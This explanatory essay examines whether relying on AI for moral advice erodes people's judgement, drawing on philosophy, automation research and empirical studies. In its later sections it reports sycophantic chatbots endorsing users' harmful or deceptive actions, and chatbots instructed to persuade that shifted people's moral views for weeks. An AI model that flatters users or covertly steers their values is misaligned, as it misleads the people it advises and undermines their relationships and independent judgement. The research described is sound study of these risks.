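Vallor says that whether a technology deskills people is an empirical question that depends on how they use it. Computers, for example, freed many office workers from filing and copying to do more demanding work. Machines could also raise moral skill. A system might point out a morally important feature of the battlefield that a soldier had missed, or tell him how well his past decisions fit the standards of restraint he is supposed to uphold. The daughter with the ailing father also practises moral judgement when a chatbot asks her what he was afraid of when he made her promise. Vallor would fully hand decisions over to machines only where human judgement is consistently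 and gravely inadequate.

### Where people learn to judge

Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, doubts that soldiers need to experience war to learn how to behave in one. His example, taken from Vallor, is Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot in Vietnam. On 16 March 1968, while American soldiers were killing unarmed villagers at My Lai, Thompson landed his helicopter between the soldiers and the fleeing villagers. Hovd points to Thompson's childhood in Georgia, where his family denounced racism, and to his involvement in the boy scouts and his church. Hovd adds that if moral skill in war could come only from war, civilians would be in no position to judge their own armies, and most soldiers would see too little fighting to acquire it.

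This is a good answer for soldiers, though less reassuring for chatbot users. Hovd relies on ordinary life to give soldiers the practice that automated warfare takes away, but people's questions to chatbots come from ordinary life.

On the other hand, people get a lot of practice at moral judgement in ordinary life. They constantly decide whether to interrupt, own up, tease or let something go, and hardly anyone asks a chatbot about these decisions. Someone who makes twenty such judgements a day and asks about one a week still makes 139 out of 140 without a chatbot. This matters for the third step of Vallor's argument, which depends on machines removing a substantial share of people's practice. But the questions people do ask are probably harder than the rest, and a person may learn more from one hard decision about her father than from a month of small ones.

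A research project described in the Australian National University's *Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence* identifies another way AI could weaken moral skill, one that doesn't depend on how often people practise moral judgement. If an AI replaced a country's highest court and gave verdicts without reasons, lawyers would study how to predict its rulings and gradually stop thinking about what makes a ruling right. The researchers expect the same to happen to moral skill if people defer to systems that don't explain themselves. Chatbots do give reasons, so the argument applies to them only to the extent that people skip the reasons and read just the recommendation.

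### Surroundings that invite people not to think

Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, thinks it expects too much of individuals to answer Vallor's argument with self-discipline, such as making a decision before asking a machine. People develop their abilities largely in response to what their surroundings encourage them to do. A library encourages them to read, and an assistant that offers to plan the day encourages them to follow its plan. Ferdman calls surroundings that limit people's chances to develop and use human capacities *capacity-hostile environments*. She argues that only "virtuous superheroes", a phrase she borrows, would keep exercising their judgement in such surroundings by willpower alone.

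She accepts the loss of some skills, such as basket weaving, since people now spend that time on other things. But she objects to losing the capacities to reason, care for others, create and persevere, because she holds that using these well is part of a good human life. Someone who measures a good life by how happy it is could accept her account of how capacities decline and still ask what harm the decline does.

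Ferdman's main example is the AI personal assistant. A good mentor steps back as the pupil improves, but the assistant stays available and keeps offering help. She also thinks a skilled person decides for herself when to act, whereas someone with a mere habit responds to a trigger. Suppose the father has moved into the care home, and the daughter's assistant detects that she hasn't visited since Sunday and puts a visit in her diary for Thursday. She goes, and they have a good afternoon. But she didn't notice that he might be lonely, and noticing is a large part of moral competence.

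Ferdman also argues that people learn to value good judgement from friends, parents and colleagues who value it, so a society that consults machines instead could lose both the skill and interest in it. Zheng and colleagues found no sign in their surveys that chatbots are replacing human advisers.

Ferdman accepts that using an assistant as a calendar or a sounding board is harmless if people exercise their capacities elsewhere. She worries about one system that plans, writes, advises and keeps people company, so her claim is hard to test on any single product.

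### The ironies of automation

Engineers had faced a similar problem decades earlier in factories and aircraft. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the human operator. The operator mostly watches a process run by itself and has to take over when it goes wrong.

By the time an operator has to take over from an automated system, he is out of practice. Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator moves a process to a new level quickly and smoothly, while a novice overshoots in one direction and then the other. An expert who has only watched for years may have become a novice again. He also has to take over when the process is behaving strangely, so he needs more skill than usual. At one plant, managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.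 Bainbridge connects this with how much skill matters to the people who have it, since a skilled operator knows he can take over if he has to. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may require the most spending on human training.

Bainbridge's remark about generations may matter most for moral judgement. She reported a concern that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later operators could not be expected to have. The daughter had decades of practice in moral decisions before she used a chatbot, but her teenage son has had much less. If he asks a chatbot whether to tell a friend's parents about the friend's drinking, and asks again about the next ten similar problems, he may never acquire the skill that his mother could lose.

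The comparison with automated plants is imperfect, though. The technology ethicist Brian Patrick Green notes that airline pilots leave the uneventful parts of a flight to the autopilot but handle takeoff and landing themselves, because those are the skills they must not lose. People who ask a chatbot for moral advice do nearly the opposite. They make easy choices, such as not stealing, without help and ask about harder ones, such as a decision about a care home. Bainbridge's irony applies better when people delegate moral decisions than when they ask for advice. A program might settle hundreds of routine requests for leave or refunds and pass the unusual ones to a manager who hasn't settled an ordinary one in months.

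Loss of skill can also cancel out improvements in the machine. Suppose a machine gets 10% of cases wrong and the people who check its answers catch 60% of its errors. The share of cases that still go wrong is:

remaining errors = machine's error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

| Who checks | Machine's error rate | Errors caught | Remaining errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in practice | 10% | 60% | 4% |
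| People out of practice | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| People out of practice, with a better machine | 5% | 20% | 4% |

Once people catch only 20% of the errors, engineers have to halve the machine's error rate, from 10% to 5%, to bring the share of cases that go wrong back to 4%. These invented figures assume that people never overrule a correct answer and that the better machine's errors are as easy to spot as the old one's. They may well be harder to spot, since engineers tend to fix the obvious errors first. If people caught only 10% of the remaining errors, 4.5% of cases would go wrong.

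People could still do better with the machine than without it, even after their skills had faded. If people in full practice got 15% of cases wrong on their own, they would gain by using the older machine, because people with faded skills and that machine together get only 8% wrong. The lost skill would matter most when the machine was unavailable or met a case of a kind it handles badly. The Australian project gives another reason to keep the skill. AI systems learn from past data and so tend to reproduce past values, and someone has to be able to tell when those values need changing.

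### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

Some striking evidence that experts get worse after using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI to detect polyps in late 2021. Examinations were then randomly assigned to be done with or without AI, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. The researchers compared examinations done without AI before and after its introduction, by 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

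The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the introduction of AI and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. At the old rate, they would have found them in about 39 more patients. The HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% range of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the decrease, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but it could be small.

AI was assigned at random, so the doctors can't have kept it for the patients most likely to have adenomas. The comparison between earlier and later patients has no such safeguard. Older people and men have more adenomas, for instance, so a change in the mix of patients could produce a drop. That doesn't seem to explain the drop here, because the raw figures imply that the odds of finding an adenoma fell by about 27%, and the fall was 31% after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and other factors. But the centres may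 have changed in other ways over those months, such as how many patients each doctor saw in a day.

In an article on The Hospitalist's website, Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the drop appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors, and that it pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". That need not mean a loss of ability. Someone who has done 2,000 colonoscopies probably does not forget within a few months what an adenoma looks like. More likely, a doctor who has got used to the computer pointing out polyps searches a little less carefully when it is off. The missed adenomas matter to patients either way, but researchers could check this explanation by taking the AI away for a month or two and seeing whether detection recovers.

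The result applies best to moral judgement that also consists in noticing things. A carer who expects the chatbot to raise whatever matters may stop looking for it herself. But the doctors repeated one narrow task, and AI did part of it in many of their examinations, whereas people use chatbots for a small share of their moral judgements. Doctors can also learn from the laboratory whether a growth was an adenoma. People seldom get such clear feedback on their moral judgements, so a decline would be harder to notice.

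### Essays, exams and accounts

A 2025 study from the MIT Media Lab, led by Nataliya Kosmyna, received far more publicity. Fifty-four people, mostly students, wrote short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither, while electrodes on their scalps recorded brain activity. The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity between brain regions. After the first session, 15 of its 18 members could not correctly quote from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. Eighteen people returned for a later session, in which the ChatGPT users wrote unaided and the unaided writers used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users again showed weaker connectivity than people who had been writing without help.

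Work Shift, a news site about education and jobs, writes that an MIT Media Lab study linked excessive reliance on AI to "cognitive atrophy". The essay experiment can't support so strong a claim. People who have a machine write their sentences will do less mental work and remember less of the wording. Only the final session bears on lasting effects, and it involved very few people. The education researchers Vitomir Kovanovic and Rebecca Marrone also pointed out that the unaided writers had practised the task three times, while the former ChatGPT users were doing it without help for the first time. That practice could explain the difference between the groups even if ChatGPT had done its users no harm.

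Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a better test of learning, in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, because every pupil later took an exam without help. Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practised mathematics in classes randomly assigned to use GPT-4 or not. Pupils with an ordinary chat version scored 48% higher on the practice problems than pupils without AI, but 17% lower on the exam. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

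These pupils resemble the son more than his mother, because they had failed to acquire a skill rather than lost one. They had appeared to do well all the same, and the son might similarly give his friends sensible advice for years by passing on what the chatbot told him. The comparison has limits, since a mathematics exam tests recently taught methods with known answers, and there is no such exam on whether to report a friend's drinking.

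Other research on learning is more encouraging. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) cites a large meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many studies and found that using ChatGPT improved learning overall. The benefit declined when people used ChatGPT for a long time or let it replace their own thinking. A second meta-analysis found large gains overall, but smaller gains or even losses for higher-order skills. Moral judgement is probably more like those skills than like remembering facts, though no one has shown that AI affects it in the same way.

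According to Work Shift, researchers at Aalto University in Finland studied an accounting firm where reliance on automation had made staff complacent and eroded their competence and their ability to assess the software's output. This last ability falls from 60% to 20% in the example of the checkers. The study covers only one firm, however, and accountants can usually find out eventually whether the books balance.

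### Research on moral deskilling itself

None of these studies measured moral judgement. Žnidarič and colleagues looked for research on any harm digital technology does to human thinking and collected 937 papers, of which 584 were empirical. Only 21 of the empirical papers were specifically about AI, and these relied heavily on self-reports. The review found mostly conceptual work on moral deskilling, consisting of philosophical arguments, narrative reviews and a smaller number of systematic reviews. It mentions one classroom study with some empirical bearing, which found that AI had a modest effect on students' development, consistent with AI displacing human contact and reflection.

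The review set out to find harms and did not assess the quality of the studies, so it can't show whether technology does more harm than good. But its search was designed to gather every documented harm and had found hardly any measurements of this one when it ended in August 2025, which is stronger evidence that few existed than a less targeted search would provide.

Computer scientists have paid the subject even less attention. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers at the leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on deskilling. A keyword search will miss papers that use other words, but it probably would not miss a whole field of research.

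D3 is therefore a prediction with a plausible mechanism behind it, some support from neighbouring skills and almost no direct evidence.

### How to test it

The Australian project's team thought that the technology was moving too fast to wait for a long study. They proposed a laboratory experiment in which either the participants or a machine make the moral decisions in an activity, and the participants then get a chance to cheat on a task. If people cheat more after the machine has decided, their moral behaviour has changed in some way. But people who cheat usually know that it is wrong, so the experiment would test their motivation more than their judgement. It would also be too short to show whether people lose a skill.

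A longer study would have to separate the effects of chatbot advice from differences that already existed between heavy and light users. Confusing the two is a familiar mistake in research on children and screens. Žnidarič and colleagues describe many studies in which heavy viewing predicted later problems with attention or language. The link often shrank or disappeared once researchers allowed for parents' education and income, and some children watched more because they already had difficulties. Similarly, people who find moral decisions hard, or whose marriages are breaking up, may ask chatbots for more advice. Heavy users would then do worse on a test of judgement even if the advice had no effect on them.

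Random assignment would solve this. Researchers could recruit several thousand people in their late teens, test their moral judgement and pay a randomly chosen half not to ask machines for moral advice. Every six months for three years, everyone would judge new cases without a machine. The cases would be as messy as real ones, with the important fact placed among less important details. Raters who didn't know which group each participant was in would mark the reasons as well as the verdicts. On some cases, participants would earn a bonus for a careful answer. If the bonus closed the gap between the groups, the heavier users would have lost the habit of judging but not the ability.

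The arithmetic helps to explain why nobody has done it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, each group needs about this many people:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

A loss of 0.1 standard deviations would be too small to notice in any one person but could matter across a whole society. Detecting it would take about 1,570 people in each group. Many of those paid to stop asking machines would ask anyway. If only 40% stopped because of the payment, the average difference between the groups would fall to 0.04 standard deviations, and each group would need about 9,800 people.

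Even that study could miss the harm that worries Ferdman. If everyone's friends and teachers use chatbots, someone who abstains still grows up among people who have stopped valuing independent judgement, so abstainers' judgement declines along with users'. To detect this, researchers would have to assign whole schools or towns to use chatbots or abstain.

### Writing, calculators and spare time

Warnings of this kind go back at least to Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates worries that writing will weaken people's memories because they will trust something outside themselves. He may have been right, but few people would give up writing for a better memory. The Australian project counts writing and the printing press among the inventions that made moral progress possible. Calculators caused similar alarm, but Work Shift reports that students with sustained access to them generally used a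 wider range of approaches to solve problems.

But a pupil works out which sum to do before using a calculator. The daughter uses a chatbot in much the same way when she asks how people with dementia fare after a move. When she asks what she should do, the chatbot also decides which questions need answering. Calculators are also so reliable that a pupil who forgets long division loses little, whereas a chatbot may change its moral advice when the daughter rewords her question. The history of calculators is therefore encouraging evidence about asking machines for facts, but much weaker evidence about deferring to them on moral questions.

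Others hope that machines will free people for better things. The Australian project describes service robots that would order the groceries and cook, leaving parents more time for their children. That sounds right, but such a robot would mostly take over chores, so the parents would lose little practice in judging. Green asks whether people could leave the easier moral problems to AI and concentrate on world peace and hunger. Bainbridge's point applies again, because people learn to handle hard cases partly by handling easy ones. In *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* (2017), Vallor also doubts that automation will keep creating new and richer areas for human expertise. Still, an exhausted carer who hands over some work may judge better after a night's sleep than after another evening of practice.

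### How much is there to lose?

Unaided moral judgement is often poor. People excuse their friends, favour themselves and act out of anger. Vallor discusses the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argued that machines without fear or a desire for revenge could behave better in war than soldiers do. She grants that any moral assessment would have to take fewer civilian deaths into account. If people judge badly, better decisions may be worth the loss of some of their skill.

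My Lai supports both sides. Soldiers there murdered between 347 and 504 people, which a machine incapable of rage might not have done. But the army sent them because its intelligence had wrongly identified the village as an enemy stronghold. A machine acting on the same intelligence could have attacked too, and someone would have had to see, as Thompson did, that the people running away were not a threat. Vallor admits that not every commanding officer has this skill, but argues that disaster becomes much more likely when nobody in the chain of command has it. A fall in average judgement may therefore matter less than a fall in the number of people who judge unusually well.

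D2 is also weak where people's judgement is poor. Practice improves a skill when people find out what they got wrong. Vallor's own account includes guidance and correction, but much everyday moral practice has neither. Susan, the pupil who makes excuses for her friends when they bully a new girl, could do so for years and get better only at making excuses. If a machine explained to her why the teasing had become cruel, she might learn more than from another year of deciding alone.

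## Lasting influence and dependence on a few advisers

People can keep the ability to judge but stop using it. Suppose the daughter reasons as well as ever, but no longer answers her brother's messages about their father until a chatbot has told her what would be fair. She would do well on any test of moral skill, but she still depends on the chatbot because she is unwilling to judge without it. If it is wrong about what she owes her brother, she will act on the mistake.

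However, not every lost skill matters. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) argue that losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see their situation accurately, to judge it by their own values or to act on those values. Moral judgement is clearly one of the skills people need for this.

A society can depend on one adviser even if none of its members does. If ten million people each ask the same chatbot one moral question a year, none of them loses the skill or habit of making moral judgements, but the same error in the chatbot's answers may affect many of their decisions.

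### How often people hand over value judgements

Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week of December 2025. An automated classifier rated how far each user had left moral judgement to the chatbot. Anthropic, which employs some of the researchers, published these rates:

| Level | What the user does | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
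| Mild | Sometimes asks for Claude's opinion on values, but keeps the final say | 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | Regularly asks for verdicts, such as whether they are a good person | 1 in 210 |
| Severe | Systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |

Together these make up about 2% of all conversations, a total that includes the many about software. In the moderate and severe cases, users nearly always asked directly for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong", and rarely disputed the answer. About one conversation in 2,500 showed severe reliance on Claude for daily life, with some users asking whether to shower or eat first.

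The figures count conversations, not people, and the classifier rated each conversation separately. Someone who asked Claude a moral question every day for a week, each in a new chat, might therefore be counted as seven mild cases.

Sharma and colleagues stress that handing over a judgement isn't always harmful. They found no conversation in their sample in which a user had clearly adopted a value judgement at odds with their own values. But they could detect this only if the user said so in the same conversation, and people who have gradually taken on someone else's values may never notice. Regret about actions was easier to find. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote, then came back to complain that "it wasn't me".

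*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) followed individual users over time through chat histories donated by 52 people, about 140,000 prompts. It separated requests for a judgement or decision ("Was I unfair to my brother?") from requests for help in reaching one ("How might my brother see this?"). Among personal questions with no factual answer, the share that asked for a judgement or decision rose over time. The donors underestimated how often they made such requests, and many were unhappy when they saw the figures. Fifty-two volunteers can't represent all users, but their surprise suggests that they had not deliberately chosen to rely on a machine this much.

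People have always used outside help, such as coin tosses, to make up their minds. *LLMs as Oracles* cites research showing that people's feelings about how a coin lands reflect what they already wanted. If the daughter tosses a coin and is disappointed when it comes up "care home", she has learned something about her own view. A chatbot gives her a confident, detailed answer that leaves her less to work out. Unlike the result of a coin toss, its answer may also depend on what she seems to want.

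### Eleven models and the people they flattered

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, made the best-known study of what such flattery does to people. *Science* published the work in March 2026. The team first measured sycophancy in 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, using three sets of material:

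- 3,027 open-ended requests for personal advice, each with a reply from a columnist or a Reddit user;
- 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors asked whether they had behaved badly, and where the community's verdict was that they had;
- more than 6,000 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as deceiving or neglecting someone.

For the advice requests and the harmful actions, GPT-4o sorted the models' replies, and the researchers calculated:

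endorsement rate = replies that explicitly endorse the user's action ÷ (replies that explicitly endorse it + replies that explicitly don't)

On the advice requests, human replies endorsed the user 39% of the time, while the models averaged about 86%, or 47 percentage points more. The models cleared the Reddit authors in 51% of cases and endorsed the harmful actions in 47%. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that the models endorsed users "49% more often" than people did on the advice requests and Reddit posts. This must also mean percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero and a relative increase from zero can't be calculated.

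The advice requests give the clearest evidence of flattery, though the rate counts only replies that explicitly took a side. A typical model did so in 885 of the 3,027 cases. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted the other replies in different ways.

The Reddit result is harder to interpret. The models had to choose between two verdicts, so a model that guessed at random would have cleared half the authors. Testing the models on posts whose authors the community had cleared would help to distinguish flattery from guessing, since a model that flattered would clear nearly all of those authors too, while one that guessed would clear only half.

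The models seldom told people bluntly that they were right. One user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. Stanford University quotes a model's reply that his actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

Two experiments then tested how such replies affect people. In one, 804 people imagined that they had written a Reddit post, then read a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

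Participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologising, doing something to make things better and changing their own behaviour. The table compares people who got the flattering replies with those who got the critical ones.

| | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
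| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Likelihood of using the model again for similar questions | 13% higher | 13% higher |

Participants wanted to return to the flattering model partly because they thought it was good. They rated its replies about 9% higher for quality and trusted its competence and integrity more. They were also equally likely to describe the flattering and critical models as objective. People can discount the opinion of a friend they know always takes their side, but these participants thought they were getting an outside view.

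The flattering model's replies mentioned the other person in the conflict less often and were less likely to include that person's point of view. This may explain why people became less willing to apologise. If the daughter complains that her brother never visits, and the chatbot's reply discusses only how tired she is, she may never consider that he lives four hours away and feels guilty about not visiting.

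### Compared with a neutral adviser

Both experiments compared flattery with criticism, so the difference between the groups could have arisen because flattery made people more self-righteous, criticism made them humbler, or both. Unsurprisingly, people would also rather return to a model that offers approval than to one that offers condemnation. In the real conflicts, nobody checked who had been in the wrong, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

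Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included a neutral chatbot, which set out several points of view without taking sides. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a flattering chatbot did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more, or make them worse at taking that person's perspective, than a conversation with the neutral one did. This suggests criticism accounted for part of the difference Cheng and colleagues found, though the two teams did not measure the same things.

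Flattery did affect whom people wanted to ask. A three-week trial randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed a personal matter with it every other day. By the end, people with the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. This effect is small, but it appeared even though the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations.

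People in the flattered group were also slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent as much time with them. They felt nearly as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, which seems to explain part of the drop. People used to a chatbot that never disagrees may be disappointed by a sister who listens but sometimes objects.

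In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They mostly said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

These findings show a change in where people would turn for advice, which is an earlier step towards dependence, but not that people became unable to decide without a chatbot. *LLMs as Oracles* adds some evidence about the next step. Among 1,015 people who used chatbots over a longer period, those with sycophantic or biased models asked for judgements and decisions more often.

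Companies can reduce flattery. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance in spring 2026, and in 25% of those about relationships. Claude was twice as likely to flatter people who pushed back as those who didn't. Anthropic then trained its next models on invented relationship problems in which users push back. When tested on difficult real conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor. Other parts of the training had also changed, so the new material may not explain the whole improvement.

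### Influence that lasts two weeks

An adviser with steady views of its own could change what people think, whereas a flattering one mostly confirms what they already believe. Two experiments released in April 2026 tested whether such changes last. Earlier experiments on moral advice had mostly measured people's answers a few minutes after they read the advice.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two versions of GPT-4o, one that argued from deontological principles and one from utilitarian ones. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the models and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged the same dilemmas alone again.

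In ten of the dilemmas, harming someone would produce the best overall result, so the two theories conflict. In the other ten, a similar harm would achieve too little to justify it, so both theories reject it. This design gives each person two separate scores:

U = (share of harms rejected when the theories agree) − (share rejected when they conflict)

D = (share rejected when they conflict) ÷ (1 − U)

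U measures the utilitarian inclination and D the deontological one. Someone who rejects nine of the ten harms that both theories reject, and five of the ten on which they conflict, has a U of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and a D of 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 0.83. If she later rejects only three of the second ten, her U rises to 0.6 and her D falls to 0.75. Someone who cares about harm but is open to trade-offs can therefore score highly on both.

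People moved towards the theory their model had argued for. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. The deontological shift had partly faded, but the utilitarian shift had not fallen significantly. With a difference of 0.73, a randomly chosen person from the utilitarian model's group would have a higher utilitarian score than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 70% of the time, compared with 50% if the models had made no difference.

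Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the arguments, but people may simply have remembered their answers. They had discussed each dilemma and settled on a verdict, which is memorable, and the final test used the same 20 dilemmas. Testing people on new dilemmas would show whether they had changed how they think about morality or only their views on these cases.

In a second experiment, 274 Americans discussed the dilemmas and then gave their views on 11 policies that the models had never mentioned, such as mandatory vaccination, restrictions on guns and the death penalty. The researchers estimated that the deontological model, by raising people's deontological inclination, made them less willing to vote for all 11. Their explanation is that people who want above all to avoid doing wrong prefer to leave things as they are. The utilitarian model had no such effect.

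These estimates are less certain than the shifts in the dilemma scores. The experiment randomly assigned which model people talked to, but not how deontological they became, so other differences between people could explain part of the link with their policy views. People also answered the policy questions straight after the dilemmas, so this experiment doesn't show that the effect lasts.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, used a chatbot that tried to change people's minds. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly. Each person then discussed four acts with the persuasive chatbot and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the person had rated the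 act above 5, and for strictness if they had rated it below 5.

| The chatbot argued for | People | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |

The shifts were slightly larger after two weeks, and the researchers describe the effect as strengthening. But the changes between the second and third ratings were not significant, so there is better evidence that the effect lasted than that it grew.

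Another weakness of the design is that the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people give them again. The comparison acts don't fully rule out drift as the explanation, because their average rating was already near the middle, so upward and downward drift could have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report further checks that excluded this explanation.

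Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that participants didn't notice the attempt to persuade them. This evidence is indirect, since people can notice that someone is arguing a case and still like them.

Both April experiments are small, and in both the researchers told the models which view to hold or push. They show what a company or government could deliberately do with a chatbot, at least for two weeks, but not that ordinary chatbots, which often adapt to the user, have the same effect.

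### Five judges or one

If a single adviser can shift many people's views in the same direction, it matters whether those people were more useful to one another when they judged separately. Suppose that moral questions have right answers and that each of five members of a hospital's ethics committee gets them right 70% of the time. If they judge independently and then vote, the majority is right whenever three, four or five of them are:

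P = 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 = 0.84

No member is right more than 70% of the time, but the committee is right 84% of the time because the majority outvotes a minority's mistakes. If all five members copy one adviser who is right 70% of the time, they always agree, so their five votes contain no more information than one and the committee is right only 70% of the time.

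Nobody has shown that a machine is right 90% of the time. But if one were, the committee would do better to copy it than to vote, and would need nine independent members to match it by voting. The committee could do better still if its members first judged for themselves, then followed the machine unless at least four of the five disagreed with it.

| How the committee decides | Decision is right | Nobody has the right answer, including the machine |
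|---|---|---|
| All copy one 70% adviser | 70% | 30% |
| Independent members vote | 84% | 0.2% |
| All copy a 90% machine | 90% | 10% |
| Independent members overrule a 90% machine if at least four disagree | 92.5% | Less than 0.1% |

The last column matters because a group can correct a mistake more easily if somebody in it sees the mistake. With five independent judges, someone could nearly always argue for the right answer. When everyone copies the machine, the committee is usually right, but on one question in ten every member is wrong and nobody objects.

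Dependence removes this advantage. The members can overrule the machine only if they are able and willing to form a view before they see its answer. If they have got used to asking it first, their judgement adds nothing to the machine's.

The calculation favours human judges by treating their judgements as independent, which they seldom are. Committee members have often trained at the same hospitals and read the same newspapers, and they may share the same prejudices. A machine that shared fewer of those prejudices could be valuable even if it were right less often than the members.

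### Do people already share one adviser?

A sycophantic chatbot can make people think more alike, even though it tells each of them something different. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,500 people in 30 decision settings and found that sycophantic advice narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions.

An invented example shows how this can happen. On a scale where 100 means certainty that their father should move, a sister starts at 70 and her brother at 30. The chatbot's advice corresponds to 60 for her and 45 for him. The advice is sycophantic because it leans towards each sibling's own view, but if both follow it, the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 15. Conlon and Schwardmann think that people take information from the advice and, on average, allow for its flattery. This is more encouraging than the experiments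 on interpersonal conflict, though the siblings could be converging on the same mistake.

Some evidence suggests that models' moral views vary less than people's. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports that utilitarian reasoning was the most common kind in models' answers in Arabic, Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish, although their verdicts differed between languages. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) compared models with international surveys and found that the models tended to overstate how much cultures agree on moral questions and to treat the acts in question as more acceptable than respondents did.

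*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that this could reinforce itself. Models learn the most typical patterns in human writing, and people then pick up those patterns from the models, making them even more typical. Later generations sometimes accept moral views that were once unusual, so a loss of variety could be harmful even if the typical view is right more often. Where several answers are reasonable, as they may be in the care home case, variety also lets families live by different values without any of them being wrong.

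Different chatbots don't always agree, even about who is to blame in an ordinary quarrel. A society that used many of them would have some protection against the errors of any one. It would have less if nearly everybody used the same two or three, or if all the chatbots had learned the same mistake from the same text.

### Who chooses the adviser's values

Lyu and colleagues ask whether developers should give a model fixed moral principles or let it adapt to each user's. Fixed principles may spread a few people's values to millions of users, while a model that adapts leaves users with their own values, including bad ones. If it adapted to Susan, the pupil who makes excuses for her friends, it might help her excuse the bullying.

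Sharma and colleagues favour leaving value judgements to the user because they think a chatbot that substitutes its own, however well-intentioned, risks disempowering the person. This is persuasive when the daughter is weighing her promise against her health, but less so when someone else would suffer for the user's values. A friend who objected to Susan's excuses would not wrong her.

In practice, companies make most of these decisions. Anthropic wrote the principles it uses to train Claude, and when it decided that Claude was too agreeable about relationships, it changed the advice all users of the next model would get. That change was probably for the better, but users had no vote on it, and a company could use the same method to make its chatbot favour whatever suited its business. Teng and colleagues worry about advertising in chatbots for this reason. The chatbot that earns a fee for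 every new care home resident would be an extreme case.

Users have some influence through the replies they reward. Sharma and colleagues found that people gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations in which they risked handing over their beliefs, values or decisions to a chatbot. Companies often train models on such ratings, so users could push a chatbot towards encouraging dependence without meaning to. They also tested a model that Anthropic uses to score replies during training. On 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, selecting the replies that Anthropic's model scored highest did not clearly change the share that were disempowering.

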